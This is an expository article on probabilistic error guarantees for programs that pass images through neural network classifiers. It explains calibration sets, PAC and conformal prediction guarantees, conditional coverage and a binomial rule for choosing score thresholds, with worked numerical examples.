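# Probabilistic guarantees for image-processing programs built on neural network classifiers

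## Programs that pass images through a classifier, and why they err

Many image-processing programs use a neural network to recognize what is in each picture. The network may be a classifier, which is trained to assign each picture a label such as "7" or "cat", or an object detector, which labels each object it finds and gives its position. Ordinary code then counts the labels, adds them up or picks out the pictures that match a query. Computer scientists call these neurosymbolic programs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) mentions queries over drone images that find where pedestrians often cross a road or where drivers routinely speed, to help a city decide where to put speed bumps.

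Neural network classifiers sometimes mislabel images, and a program that computes with a wrong label will often return a wrong answer. A probabilistic guarantee limits how often this happens. It relies on a set of labelled images and a mathematical argument. The program it covers can typically either decline to answer or return several possible answers.

### Two small programs

Take a program that adds the digits shown in three images. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the classifier turns each image into a whole number from 0 to 9. The rest is one line of code:

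```
total = sum(map(read_digit, images))
```

Here `map` applies the classifier to every image in the list, and `sum` adds the results. If the images show 3, 5 and 8 and the classifier labels all of them correctly, the program returns 16. If it labels the 5 as a 6, the program returns 17, and nothing in the code detects the mistake, because 17 is also a possible sum of three digits.

A program from Ramalingam and colleagues' paper counts the people within 300 pixels of a photograph's left edge. It calls an object detector, which returns a list with one entry for each object it has found. An entry holds a category ("person", "car") and the coordinates of the object's centre. The code then works in three steps:

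```
detections = detect(photo)
near_left  = filter(category = person and x ≤ 300, detections)
count      = sum(map(1, near_left))
```

The filter removes everything that is not a person and every person too far to the right. The map replaces each remaining entry with 1, and the sum of the ones is the count.

### The true output and the computed output

In the photograph that Ramalingam and colleagues use, two people are within 300 pixels of the left edge. The true output, which is what the program would return if every label it received were correct, is 2. But the detector misses a person, so the computed output is 1.

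The definition takes the code as written. If a programmer types 200 where she meant 300, the "true output" is computed with 200, and no guarantee about the labels will correct that mistake.

How much a wrong label affects a program's output depends on the code that uses it. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting the transactions above five dollars in a handwritten ledger. The ledger has four digits: a 3, a scrawl that could be 0 or 8, one that could be 6 or 9, and a 7. If the first scrawl is a 0, the right count is 2, and a classifier that reads it as an 8 makes the count 3. Confusing the 6 with the 9 doesn't change the count, since both are above five. But any single misreading changes the digit sum, although two misreadings may cancel.

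Nobody can tell whether the scrawl in the ledger is a 0 or an 8 by looking at it more closely, and Barnaby and colleagues treat the user's reading as the truth. The "correct label" is therefore in practice the label a person gave, and the true output is only as reliable as that person's labelling.

An error about one object can also make the program wrong about another. A program in the same paper crops a separate photo of each person holding a baseball bat, and it approximates "holding" as being next to a bat. In a picture of three players, the detector misses the middle player's bat, so the program leaves that player out, even though the program is correct and the player is clearly visible.

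A small error in x can also change the result of a comparison such as "x ≤ 300". Suppose a person's centre is at pixel 297 and the detector puts it at 303. The error is only six pixels, but the count is now off by one. Bastani (2021), in *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching*, encounters this problem in programs that read numbers from images and compare them, where a slightly wrong number may still be useful but the result of a comparison is either right or wrong.

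### Why a proof is out of reach

Programmers can prove some code correct for every possible input, and a sorting routine is the standard example. "Sorted" has an exact definition (no item is larger than the one after it, and the output contains the same items as the input), so there is a precise claim to prove.

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers, and nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the grids that show a person, including children, cyclists and people half hidden behind a van. If we had one, we wouldn't need the network. Bastani's *Research Statement* contrasts conventional programs, whose correctness a logical specification can express, with programs that contain learned components, where the usual goal is a measured quantity such as accuracy. His 2021 paper states that no one can ever guarantee that a network will detect the pedestrian in every image that has one.

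Researchers prove some properties of networks, such as robustness, for instance that small changes to the pixels of a given image leave its label unchanged. But robustness concerns only the network's numerical inputs and outputs, so a robust network could still consistently label a person as a lamp post.

To measure a network's accuracy, people label a set of images, run the network on them, and calculate the share of its labels that match theirs. The result applies only to images like these. Statisticians describe such a class of images with a distribution, a rule that gives the probability of encountering each possible image. Bastani suggests, as an example of a reasonable target, a network that detects 95% of the pedestrians an autonomous car encounters. Which pedestrians it encounters depends on where it drives.

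### How small errors add up

Bastani's digit classifier is right on 99.2% of images. The sum of three digits needs three correct readings, and if the errors are independent, the probability of that is

0.992 × 0.992 × 0.992 ≈ 0.976.

The classifier misreads about one digit in 125, but about one list in 42 contains a misread digit. Bastani also trained a simpler network that runs about four times as fast and is right on 98.5% of images. With that network, the same calculation gives a 95.6% chance that every digit in the list is read correctly. The chance of an error grows with the length of the list. The better classifier reads all the digits correctly about 92% of the time for a list of ten and about 45% of the time for a list of a hundred.

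Assuming independence is convenient but perhaps unrealistic, because three digits in the same sloppy handwriting are likely to be misclassified together. If errors do cluster on the same lists, fewer lists contain one. The share of affected lists is highest when no two errors fall on the same list, and even then it is three times 0.8%, or 2.4%, which is almost exactly what the multiplication gave.

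Photographs are harder than digits because a detector can overlook an object, report one that is not there, give it the wrong category or put it in the wrong place, and a crowded street gives it many chances to make each error. Bastani therefore defines a whole list of detections as right if it has as many objects as the correct list and the two lists can be paired one to one, with the centres in each pair no further apart than a set tolerance. By this standard, overlooking one bystander makes the whole list wrong, whether or not the program needed to detect that bystander.

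### What a score of 0.95 means

For each possible label, a classifier computes a score, usually between 0 and 1, and it returns the label with the highest one. These scores give a hint about which labels to doubt. A detector attaches a score to each object it reports. As *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) explains, whoever deploys a detector has to choose a threshold, such as 0.5, and the software drops every detection that scores lower. In the running example, a lower threshold might bring back the missing person, but it might also cause a coat on a hook to be counted as a third person. Some objects are missed because the detector never reports them, so they have no score at all. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out this difference from classification.

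A score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of being right only if the network is well calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition: out of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8, 80 should be right, and likewise for every other score. The paper reports that an old five-layer network came close to this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, while a far more accurate 110-layer network had an average score well above its accuracy. Part of the reason is that even after a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the quantity it minimises by raising the network's scores.

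Some classifiers' scores are too low, so lowering every score would not correct the errors. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in recent image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand categories. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, but its scores and its accuracy differed by 9.4 percentage points on average. An older model, the Vision Transformer, was right less often (81.8%), but its gap was only 3.8 points.

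The same model can also be equally confident on two tasks but much less accurate on one of them. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both pictures and text. On 2,000 questions about pictures, its average confidence score was 0.999, but only 55.6% of its answers were correct. On another set of images, its scores were just as high and 91.1% of its answers were correct. A program cannot use such scores to decide which answers to distrust, because right and wrong answers get practically the same score.

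Engineers can rescale the scores after training. In Hekler and colleagues' tests, a simple method with one adjustable parameter cut ConvNeXt's average gap from 9.4 points to 1.6. But better-calibrated scores do not by themselves ensure any particular rate of missed fires, as *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) notes, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that calibration often breaks down when the images change. Ramalingam and colleagues see a deeper obstacle in the definition of calibration, which concerns all inputs that receive one exact score, say 0.9137. The probability of meeting such an input is usually zero, so a guarantee has to group neighbouring scores in some way. This is harder still for a detector, because each object comes with several uncertain quantities (its category, height and width) that tend to be wrong together.

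The methods that do give guarantees, from Bastani and from Ramalingam and colleagues, do not assume that the score is reliable. They use it to rank candidate labels by plausibility, and they get the error rates separately. If the ranking is poor, the guarantee still holds, but the program declines to answer more often or returns a longer list of possible labels.

### Calibration sets and independent sampling

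The error rates come from a calibration set, which consists of labelled images not used to train the network. The name is a little misleading, because using such a set does not require the scores to be calibrated in Guo and colleagues' sense. Error rates measured on the training images would be lower than those on new images, because the network has already been fitted to the training images.

A calibration set, whose images have known labels, lets one check a classifier's scores against its actual accuracy. Suppose 1,000 calibration images receive a score of 0.95 or more and the classifier labels 930 of them correctly. On similar images, a score in that range then corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 93%, which is lower than the scores would suggest if read as probabilities. One can also check the whole program by running it on the known labels to get the true output and comparing that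 with its output on the classifier's labels.

The sets don't have to be very large. For the digit programs, Bastani split MNIST's 10,000 test images into two sets of 2,500 for building a program and one of 5,000 for checking it. For programs that use a detector, he had fewer images, taken from COCO, a dataset of photographs of everyday scenes. He used two sets of 1,000 for building and one of 1,503 for checking.

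All of this depends on the assumption that the calibration images and the images the program will process later are independent samples from the same distribution. "The same distribution" means that we can use digits from American bank cheques to draw conclusions about American bank cheques, but not necessarily about French ones, where people write the 1 and the 7 differently. "Independent" means that no image in the sample affects which others are included. A thousand successive frames from one street camera are far from independent because they show much the same people in much the same light, so they carry hardly more information than a handful of frames would.

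When the assumption holds, the error rate on the calibration set is evidence, but not proof, of the error rate on future images. A random sample can by chance contain too many easy images, and a guarantee must also allow for that.

### Where the approach came from

Bastani's 2021 paper draws on sketching, a branch of program synthesis, which is the study of software that writes software. In sketching, a programmer writes most of a program and leaves holes, and a tool fills the holes so that the finished program meets a specification. In Bastani's version, the holes are thresholds on a network's scores, and the specification allows a stated rate of failure.

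Bastani used statistical learning theory, which studies how far conclusions from a sample carry over to new cases, to choose a few thresholds in these programs while leaving the network unchanged. The theory can show that a network trained on enough data does about as well as the best network of its type, but not that the best one is any good. Choosing only thresholds avoids this problem because each has a setting that is certain to be safe. For example, a detector that reports a person in every image misses nobody, and a program that always returns "unknown" is never wrong. These settings are useless in practice, but they ensure that an acceptable setting exists, so the search can look for the most useful one.

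Ramalingam and colleagues instead built on conformal prediction and abstract interpretation. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a single label with a set of labels likely to contain the right one. Abstract interpretation is a technique from the 1970s for working out what a program could return when its inputs are known only roughly, for example as a range of numbers.

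## What a probabilistic guarantee can promise

A probabilistic guarantee limits how often a program's runs may fail a given condition. This limit is the error level ε. At ε = 0.05, at most 5% of runs may fail. The right condition depends on which mistakes matter to the user, and Bastani and Ramalingam and colleagues use four different conditions between them.

### Four conditions

Suppose a user wants to find every image that shows a person and can live with some false alarms. In Bastani's version, the program reports a person when the network's score for image x, written f(x), is at least 1 − c, where c is a threshold still to be chosen. The condition is

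person in x ⇒ f(x) ≥ 1 − c,

where the arrow means "if … then". An image without a person meets it whatever the program reports. For a program that counts how many images in a list show a person, the matching guarantee is

P(computed count ≥ true count) ≥ 1 − ε.

If 3 of 10 images show a person, a count of 4 is acceptable and a count of 2 is not. The total can be correct even when some images are misclassified, because one missed person and one false alarm cancel out.

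A user who adds up digits has no use for an overestimate and may prefer no answer to a wrong one:

P(output is "unknown" or output = true output) ≥ 1 − ε.

Given images of 3, 5 and 8, a program that adds the digits may return 16 or "unknown", but returning 17 is a failure. In Bastani's programs, if the classifier is not confident enough about any digit in the list, that digit is "unknown" and so is the sum.

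Sometimes a nearly right number will do. The guarantee then has a tolerance e:

P(output is "unknown" or |output − true output| ≤ e) ≥ 1 − ε.

With a tolerance of e = 1, a computed sum of 17 passes if the true sum is 16, 17 or 18. Bastani's running example, which adds at most three numbers read from images, sets e = 6 and ε = 0.05. A tolerance only makes sense for quantities, since a postcode with one wrong digit is wrong.

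Ramalingam and colleagues let the program return a set of outputs instead of a single one:

P(true output is in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − ε.

In their photograph with two people near the left edge, the ordinary program returned 1. Their method returned the range from 1 to 2, which is less precise but contains the true count.

The other three conditions can also take this last form. "Unknown" is equivalent to the set of all possible outputs, and a definite answer is a set with one member. An answer with tolerance e is the interval from e below it to e above it, and an answer of 4 that may be an overestimate is the set {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}. Mathematical limits on prediction sets therefore also apply to programs that return "unknown".

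### All images, or only the relevant ones

"The program reports a person if there is one" leads to two different guarantees, depending on which images go into the percentage. Bastani calls them the implication guarantee and the conditional guarantee:

implication: P(person present ⇒ person reported) ≥ 1 − ε

conditional: P(person reported | person present) ≥ 1 − ε

The vertical bar means "given that". The implication guarantee counts every image without a person as a success, while the conditional guarantee leaves those images out.

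Suppose 2% of images contain people, or about 20 in every 1,000. At ε = 0.05, the implication guarantee allows 50 failures per 1,000 images. A program that never reports anyone fails on only about 20, so it meets the guarantee. Under the conditional guarantee, a program may miss only 5% of the images with people, or about one of those 20.

Converting between the two is easy if the user knows what share of images contain people. If that share is 2%, the fraction of all images on which the program misses a person is 0.02 times its miss rate on images with people. Holding that miss rate to 5% through an implication guarantee then requires setting ε to 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. But the user often doesn't know the share of images with people, and it may be different next month.

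The conditional guarantee requires more labelling, because only images with people count as calibration examples. Bastani notes that with few of them, the estimated error rate is noisy and his algorithm becomes very conservative. For example, with ε = 0.05 and a 5% calibration risk, a perfect record on 58 such images is not quite enough evidence, because a program that misses 5% of people would achieve it about 5.1% of the time. With fewer than 59, his method reports a person in every image. At 2% prevalence, collecting 59 images with people requires labelling roughly 2,950 images.

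The same choice arises when a program can return "unknown". Bastani's list-processing programs have an implication guarantee, which limits wrong answers as a share of all inputs. A program that returns "unknown" on 90% of lists and is wrong on half of the rest would meet this guarantee at ε = 0.05, because it is wrong on only 5% of all inputs, even though half of the answers it gives are wrong. A conditional guarantee, which Bastani mentions as an alternative, would limit the error rate among those answers.

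### The luck of the calibration set

The calibration set used to fix the program's thresholds is drawn at random, and so are the new images the program later processes. For a given calibration set Z, let err(Z) be the share of new images on which the resulting program fails. This share is lower for some draws of Z than for others.

A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") treats the two kinds of chance separately:

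P(err(Z) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the calibration risk, the probability of drawing a calibration set that yields a program with too many failures. In *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, Bian and Barber (2022) trace this kind of guarantee to work by Wilks and Wald in the 1940s on tolerance limits, which are ranges that contain a stated share of a population with a stated confidence.

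The usual conformal guarantee has no δ. It limits the average of err(Z) over all the calibration sets one might have drawn:

average of err(Z) ≤ ε.

This is the same as requiring that the probability of failure be at most ε over the joint draw of the calibration set and the new image. Ramalingam and colleagues state their guarantee in this form, but their experiments use a slightly stronger variant of conformal prediction.

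If a hundred cities each collect their own calibration set from the same kind of street photographs, an averaged guarantee at ε = 0.05 allows every city's program to fail on 5% of images. It also allows five cities' programs to fail on every image if the other 95 never fail. Bian and Barber use this extreme case to show that an averaged guarantee may be of little use to someone who has already calibrated. A PAC guarantee with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 rules this case out, because the programs in about 99 of the 100 cities must fail on at most 5% of images. The remaining city's program could still fail on every image.

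Each city calibrates only once. With the PAC guarantee, its engineers can conclude that their program fails on at most 5% of images unless they drew one of the unlucky 1% of calibration sets. With the averaged guarantee, the failure rate is at most 5% on average over all the calibration sets they could have drawn. Their own program's failure rate may be higher, and it stays higher because the program uses the same thresholds for every image.

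The two guarantees constrain each other. If the average failure rate is at most 5%, then at most 10% of calibration sets can lead to a failure rate above 50%, because a larger share would push the average over 5%. A PAC guarantee also implies an averaged one at level ε + δ, because calibration sets with a failure rate above ε add at most δ to the average.

For the simplest conformal method the extreme case cannot arise. In this method, called split conformal prediction, one trains the network first and then sets a single threshold with separate calibration images. Bian and Barber quote a bound by Vovk for it. With n calibration images, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

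err(Z) ≤ ε + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For n = 2,500 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.024. With 95% probability, a program calibrated for an average failure rate of 5% therefore has an actual failure rate of at most about 7.4%. An engineer who wants a PAC guarantee at 5% can calibrate for about 2.5%. With 1,000 images, she would have to calibrate for about 1.1%.

That margin makes the sets larger, which is a reason to prefer the averaged guarantee when an occasional bad calibration is tolerable. The averaged guarantee is also nearly exact. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) restates the standard result that, if ties between scores have probability zero, the average coverage of split conformal prediction exceeds 1 − ε by at most 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 calibration images and ε = 0.05, the average coverage is between 95% and 95.1%.

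Some other conformal methods lack this protection. "Full" conformal prediction sets no examples aside and instead refits the model for every candidate answer. Bian and Barber prove that, with some learning algorithms, full conformal prediction has almost no coverage for a share of data sets approaching ε, even though its average coverage meets the guarantee. They constructed these algorithms to produce the failure, so the result rules out a general proof of protection but doesn't show that the failure is common. Programs that use an already trained network can avoid the problem by using the split method.

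### Useless programs that meet every condition

Each of the four conditions has a program that meets it without looking at the image.

| Condition | A useless program that meets it | What else to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No missed person | Reports a person in every image | False alarms |
| Right answer or "unknown" | Always returns "unknown" | Abstention rate |
| Within tolerance e, or "unknown" | Always returns "unknown"; or answers 13 for every sum of three digits, with e = 14 | Abstention rate, and the size of e |
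| Set contains the true output | Always returns every possible output | Set size |

The sum of three digits lies between 0 and 27, so 13 is never more than 14 away from it.

A probabilistic guarantee limits a program's failures, but neither Bastani nor Ramalingam and colleagues can promise in advance how useful the program will be, because that depends on the network.

Comparing two programs by abstention rate or average set size requires holding ε fixed, because a program that always answers has an abstention rate of zero, however often it is wrong. Programs with the same average set size can also behave very differently. With ten possible labels, an average of 1.9 could mean two labels for nearly every image, or one label for 90% of the images and all ten for the rest.

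The abstention rate and the set size are at least easy to measure on unlabelled images, because counting "unknown" answers or the labels in a set doesn't require knowing the true output, whereas counting false alarms does.

### Averages over images

All of these guarantees, including PAC guarantees, limit the failure rate across all images together. If 5% of a city's photographs come from night-time cameras, a program that fails on all of those and no others still meets its guarantee at ε = 0.05. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example, in which a doctor's predicted ranges are right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for everyone under 25.

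One would rather have a guarantee for each image:

P(true output is in the prediction set | image = x) ≥ 1 − ε, for every x.

Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can achieve this without assumptions about the distribution. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, a method that predicts a number and meets this standard for every distribution must return ranges with infinite average length at almost every input.

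Digit classification shows why. Take an image x that is not in the calibration set. Its true label might be 7 or 1, and the calibration images would look the same either way. A method that has to be right about x with 95% probability, whichever label is true, must therefore include each of the ten digits at least 95% of the time, so its sets for x contain at least 9.5 digits on average. A useless method that ignores the image can do just as well. Barber and colleagues describe one that satisfies the per-image guarantee exactly by returning every possible answer with probability 1 − ε and the empty set otherwise.

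The theorem concerns distributions in which no single input has a positive probability, so it does not strictly apply to digital images, of which there are only finitely many of a given size. In practice this hardly helps, because a camera almost never takes the same picture twice. It would help more to assume that similar images have similar error rates. Under that assumption, the calibration images near x are informative about x, and some methods approach per-image coverage as the sample grows. But it is hard to see how anyone would check the assumption for street photographs.

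Barber and colleagues then ask only for 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to get this is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Failures then affect at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fall in one subgroup of 10%, its failure rate is at most 5%. The paper's main theorem shows that essentially no method can do better, apart from mixing in some empty sets as above. The requirement is so hard to meet because "every subgroup" includes contrived ones, such as a group made up largely of the images that the program gets wrong.

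### Guarantees for chosen groups

The solution is to name the groups in advance. If they don't overlap, one can calibrate each separately, with one threshold for day and another for night. This requires enough labelled images in each group. The groups can also be defined by label. Bian and Barber define label-conditional coverage as 95% coverage among the images of each category, which extends the conditional guarantee for people to every label. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) shows how to modify the split method to achieve this.

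Overlapping groups are harder, since a photograph taken on a wet night belongs to both "wet" and "night". Barber and colleagues find the threshold each group needs, then apply to each image the most cautious threshold among its groups. Gibbs and colleagues object that this can be infeasible to compute and can produce very wide ranges, with coverage far above the target.

Their own method starts from a different way of writing the per-image guarantee. Let "covered" be 1 if the set contains the true output and 0 if not. Exact coverage of 1 − ε for every image is equivalent to

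average of f(x) × (covered − (1 − ε)) = 0

for every function f that assigns weights to images. If f is 1 everywhere, the equation gives only the overall average. If f is 1 for night images and 0 for all others, it gives coverage at night. Gibbs and colleagues require the equation to hold for a limited collection of functions, which the user chooses, and so obtain a whole range of guarantees between the overall average and the impossible per-image one.

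For groups, the threshold for an image becomes a sum of adjustments, one for each group the image belongs to. A regression fits these adjustments to the calibration images together with the new image, whose unknown score it fills in with a trial value for each candidate answer. Coverage in each group G is then at least 1 − ε. If the scores vary continuously, it is also at most

1 − ε + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × P(G)).

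With 2,500 calibration images and four groups (day, night, wet, dry), coverage at night lies between 95% and about 96.6% if 10% of the images were taken at night. If only 1% were, the upper limit exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative. The lower limit still holds, but the prediction sets for night images may be much larger than necessary.

This is again an average over calibration sets, and Gibbs and colleagues note that they give no PAC guarantee. An earlier method by Jung and colleagues gives one for overlapping groups, under some assumptions about the distribution, but its margin of error shrinks much more slowly as the calibration set grows. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, the earlier method fell noticeably short of the target coverage with one group for every 10 or 20 calibration examples, while theirs stayed close to the target.

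Some researchers accept stronger assumptions to control both kinds of chance at once. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites a method by Zhang and Candès that gives approximate coverage for a particular calibration set and a particular input together, if the scores follow a mixture distribution, meaning they come from several overlapping populations. A user who doesn't want to assume this has to decide beforehand which groups matter. If nobody lists "night" as a group, the program may still fail on every night image.

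## Choosing a classifier's threshold from labelled images

To turn a score into a decision, a program needs a threshold, such as the c in "report a person if f(x) ≥ 1 − c". Bastani gives a rule for setting the threshold from calibration images so that the PAC guarantee holds. The rule limits how many calibration images the program may get wrong. This limit comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of errors in a series of independent draws.

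The examples below use ε = δ = 0.05 and n = 500 calibration images, which is a realistic number. In a test on ImageNet, Bastani used about 525 photographs of vehicles to choose a threshold for the category "car".

### The rule

Take the detector that must not miss people, and suppose that all 500 calibration images show a person, as the conditional guarantee requires. For each image, compute

z = 1 − f(x).

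The value z is the lowest setting of c at which the program reports the person, so it misses the person exactly when z > c. Someone in plain view with a score of 0.98 has z = 0.02, and someone half hidden behind a van with a score of 0.30 has z = 0.70. The rule has three steps.

1. Find the largest whole number k for which the probability of at most k errors in n draws, each with error probability ε, is at most δ:

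   Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ,

   where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n.
2. Sort the values of z from largest to smallest.
3. Set c to the value in position k + 1. At most k calibration images then have a larger z, so the program misses at most k people.

With an error probability of 5%, 500 draws produce 25 errors on average. The probability of at most 16 errors is 3.4% and of at most 17 is 5.6%, so k = 16. The threshold is the 17th largest z, which belongs to the image with the 17th lowest score. The program misses at most 16 of the 500 people, or 3.2%. The gap between 3.2% and the permitted 5% allows for the chance that the calibration images were unusually easy.

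To find k, Bastani starts from zero and adds terms until the sum would exceed δ. He works with logarithms because the terms can be tiny. For example, the probability of no errors in 500 draws is about 7 in a trillion.

Only n, ε and δ determine k, so an engineer can compute it before looking at any scores. If she then raises k to 20 because she sees too many false alarms, she loses the guarantee.

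### Why the rule gives a PAC guarantee

Let c\* be the lowest threshold that fails on at most a fraction ε of new images. Raising the threshold never causes a new failure, so the thresholds that fail too often are exactly those below c\*. The proof shows that the rule rarely picks a threshold below c\*.

- Every threshold below c\* fails on more than a share ε of images. A new image therefore has z ≥ c\* with probability at least ε.
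- Suppose the rule picks some c below c\*. By step 3, at most k calibration images have z > c, so at most k have z ≥ c\*.
- The number of calibration images with z ≥ c\* is a binomial count with n draws and a probability of at least ε per draw. Such a count is at most k with probability at most δ, by the choice of k.

The last step uses the fact that a count of at most k becomes less likely as the probability per draw rises, which *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* proves as a lemma. Some of the inequality signs in Bastani's own proof are reversed, so it has "at least k" errors where it needs "at most k".

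The argument requires the calibration images to be independent, but it assumes nothing about the quality of the scores.

Using the same images to choose a program and to test it is usually a problem. Someone who tries a thousand programs on 500 images and keeps the best one will probably keep one that did well by chance. Choosing a threshold avoids this problem because thresholds lie on a line. If any threshold below c\* has at most k errors, then at most k images have z ≥ c\*, which is unlikely. The proof therefore has to bound the probability of only this one event, however many thresholds the rule could have picked.

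### Why only the threshold is learned

The weights of a neural network have no such order. Changing one weight corrects the labels of some images and spoils the labels of others, so a guarantee for a network chosen from the calibration images would have to allow for the chance that one of a vast number of candidates did well on those images by luck. In learning theory, this allowance grows with the number of parameters to be learned and shrinks as the sample grows. For a single threshold, it is small even with a few hundred images. Unlike a network, a threshold also always has a safe extreme setting.

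The network and any rescaling of its scores must therefore be final before anyone calibrates the threshold. For this reason, *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) fits the rescaling on a separate set of images.

### The smallest usable calibration set

With very few images, not even a perfect record is convincing. A program with an error probability of ε gets all n calibration images right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so k = 0 is permissible only if

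(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = δ = 0.05, this gives n ≥ 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, so the minimum is 59 images, as stated in the previous section. The minimum rises to 93 images if one error is allowed and to 124 if two are allowed.

With 58 images or fewer, no k satisfies the condition, so Bastani sets the threshold to infinity, which makes the detector report a person in every image.

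Reducing ε requires many more additional images than reducing δ. The minimum number of images is roughly ln(1/δ)/ε, so dividing ε by five raises the minimum about fivefold, from 59 to 299. Reducing δ from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100,000 raises it only from 59 to 225. An engineer who worries about an unlucky calibration set can therefore make that risk very small with relatively few extra images.

### A classifier that declines to answer

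A digit classifier that may return "unknown" needs a different promise. It answers only if its score is above c, and when it answers, the label should be right:

answers ⇒ label right.

This is logically the same as

label wrong ⇒ returns "unknown",

which has the same form as "person present ⇒ person reported". The three steps therefore apply again, with a new z. If the classifier labels a calibration image wrongly, z is the score of that wrong label, because c has to be at least this high to suppress it. If the label is right, no threshold can make the image a failure, and the image goes to the bottom of the list with z = −∞.

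Suppose a classifier mislabels 60 of 500 calibration images. Its accuracy is 88%, about the figure Bastani gives for the network ResNet-152 on ImageNet. The threshold is the 17th highest score among the 60 wrong labels. The classifier still gives the 16 wrong labels that score above it. It returns "unknown" for the other 44 mislabelled images and for every correctly labelled image that scores no higher than the threshold. If the classifier tends to give its mistakes low scores, it loses few correct labels.

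If a classifier is accurate enough, the rule selects the lowest threshold on the list and the classifier never declines to answer. Bastani's digit classifier, for example, is right on 99.2% of images, so it would make about four errors in 500, and the rule allows 16. A program that calls the classifier several times needs a smaller ε for each call, which may require a higher threshold.

Bastani's paper states the same guarantee in two opposite directions. Its Definition 3.1 concerns a property Q and a test φ that compares a score with the threshold, and it requires Q ⇒ φ with high probability, but the sentence below the definition paraphrases this as φ ⇒ Q. The definition has the right direction for the person detector, where Q is "the image shows a person" and φ is "the program reports one". The paraphrase has the right direction for the digit classifier, where Bastani writes "the label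 is right" for Q and "the score is high enough to answer" for φ. With that Q and φ, the definition would require the classifier to answer on nearly all the images it labels correctly, so a classifier that always answers would satisfy it regardless of its mistakes. The definition fits both uses if, for the digit classifier, Q is instead "the label is wrong" and φ is "the program returns unknown".

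The implication guarantee counts all calibration images towards n, while the conditional guarantee counts only those that show a person. If only 40 of 500 images show a person, the detector can miss 16 of them and still meet the implication guarantee, but 40 images are too few for any k to meet the conditional guarantee.

The rule does not directly limit the share of wrong labels among the answers the classifier gives. The threshold determines which images the classifier answers, and raising it can increase this share if it removes a larger fraction of the right labels than of the wrong ones. The first step of the proof above would therefore fail for a rule that limited this share directly.

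### A classifier that returns a set of labels

The rule can also produce prediction sets, and this is what Park and colleagues use it for. Here z is 1 minus the score of the true label, and the classifier returns every label with a score of at least 1 − c. With c = 0.9, an image with scores of 0.71 for "7", 0.22 for "1" and 0.05 for "9" gets the set {7, 1}. The set misses the true label exactly when z > c, so the same k and the same proof apply. (Park and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the score instead, which puts the images in the same order.)

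A test of this method on ImageNet used 20,000 calibration images, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001. The binomial condition then permits about 140 errors, or 0.7%. On other images, the sets for two older networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, omitted the true label 0.66% and 0.61% of the time. Both rates are below the permitted 1% and close to the calculated 0.7%.

Park and colleagues also tried treating the scores as probabilities and adding labels, starting with the most likely, until their scores summed to 99%. In most of their tests, the resulting sets missed the true label too often. On ImageNet with rescaled scores, the error rate was nearly acceptable, but the sets were much larger than those from the calibrated threshold.

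Rescaling can still help when the threshold comes from the calibration set, even though it never changes which label of an image ranks first. All images share one threshold, and rescaling changes how their scores compare. Park and colleagues give an example with three labels. One image has a score of 1/3 for each label, and another has scores of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Any threshold low enough to keep the second label of the second image also keeps all three labels of the first. If rescaling flattens the second image's scores to about 1/2, 1/2 and 0, a threshold of 2/5 keeps both of its plausible labels and none of the first image's. In the experiments, rescaling made the sets smaller for AlexNet but larger for GoogLeNet, so it is worth trying both versions on images outside the calibration set.

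Their video test is a less convincing check of the guarantee. The task was to follow an object from one frame to the next, with 5,000 calibration examples and the same ε and δ. All the examples came from 99 videos, and neighbouring frames of a video are far from independent. At these settings, the condition for k = 0 requires 1,146 independent examples, so 99 would be far too few if each video counted as one.

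### The conformal quantile

Split conformal prediction sorts the same values of z but permits more errors, because it guarantees only that the failure rate, averaged over calibration sets, is at most ε. The number of errors it permits follows from a symmetry argument.

Put the new image together with the n calibration images and rank all n + 1 by z, from largest to smallest. If the images are independent draws from one distribution and no two values are equal, the new image is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. When c is the calibration value in position k + 1, the new image fails exactly when at most k calibration images have a larger z than it does. That means its rank is k + 1 or better, which has probability

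(k + 1) / (n + 1).

The averaged failure rate is at most ε when k + 1 ≤ ε(n + 1), so we use the largest k that satisfies this. For n = 500 and ε = 0.05, ε(n + 1) is 25.05, so k = 24. The threshold is the 25th largest z, called the conformal quantile. The averaged failure rate is then 25/501, or 4.99%, so averaged coverage is 95.01%.

Papers often express the same calculation in p-values. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* defines the p-value of a candidate label as the fraction of the calibration images and the new image, taken together, that fit their labels no better than the new image fits the candidate. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value exceeds ε.

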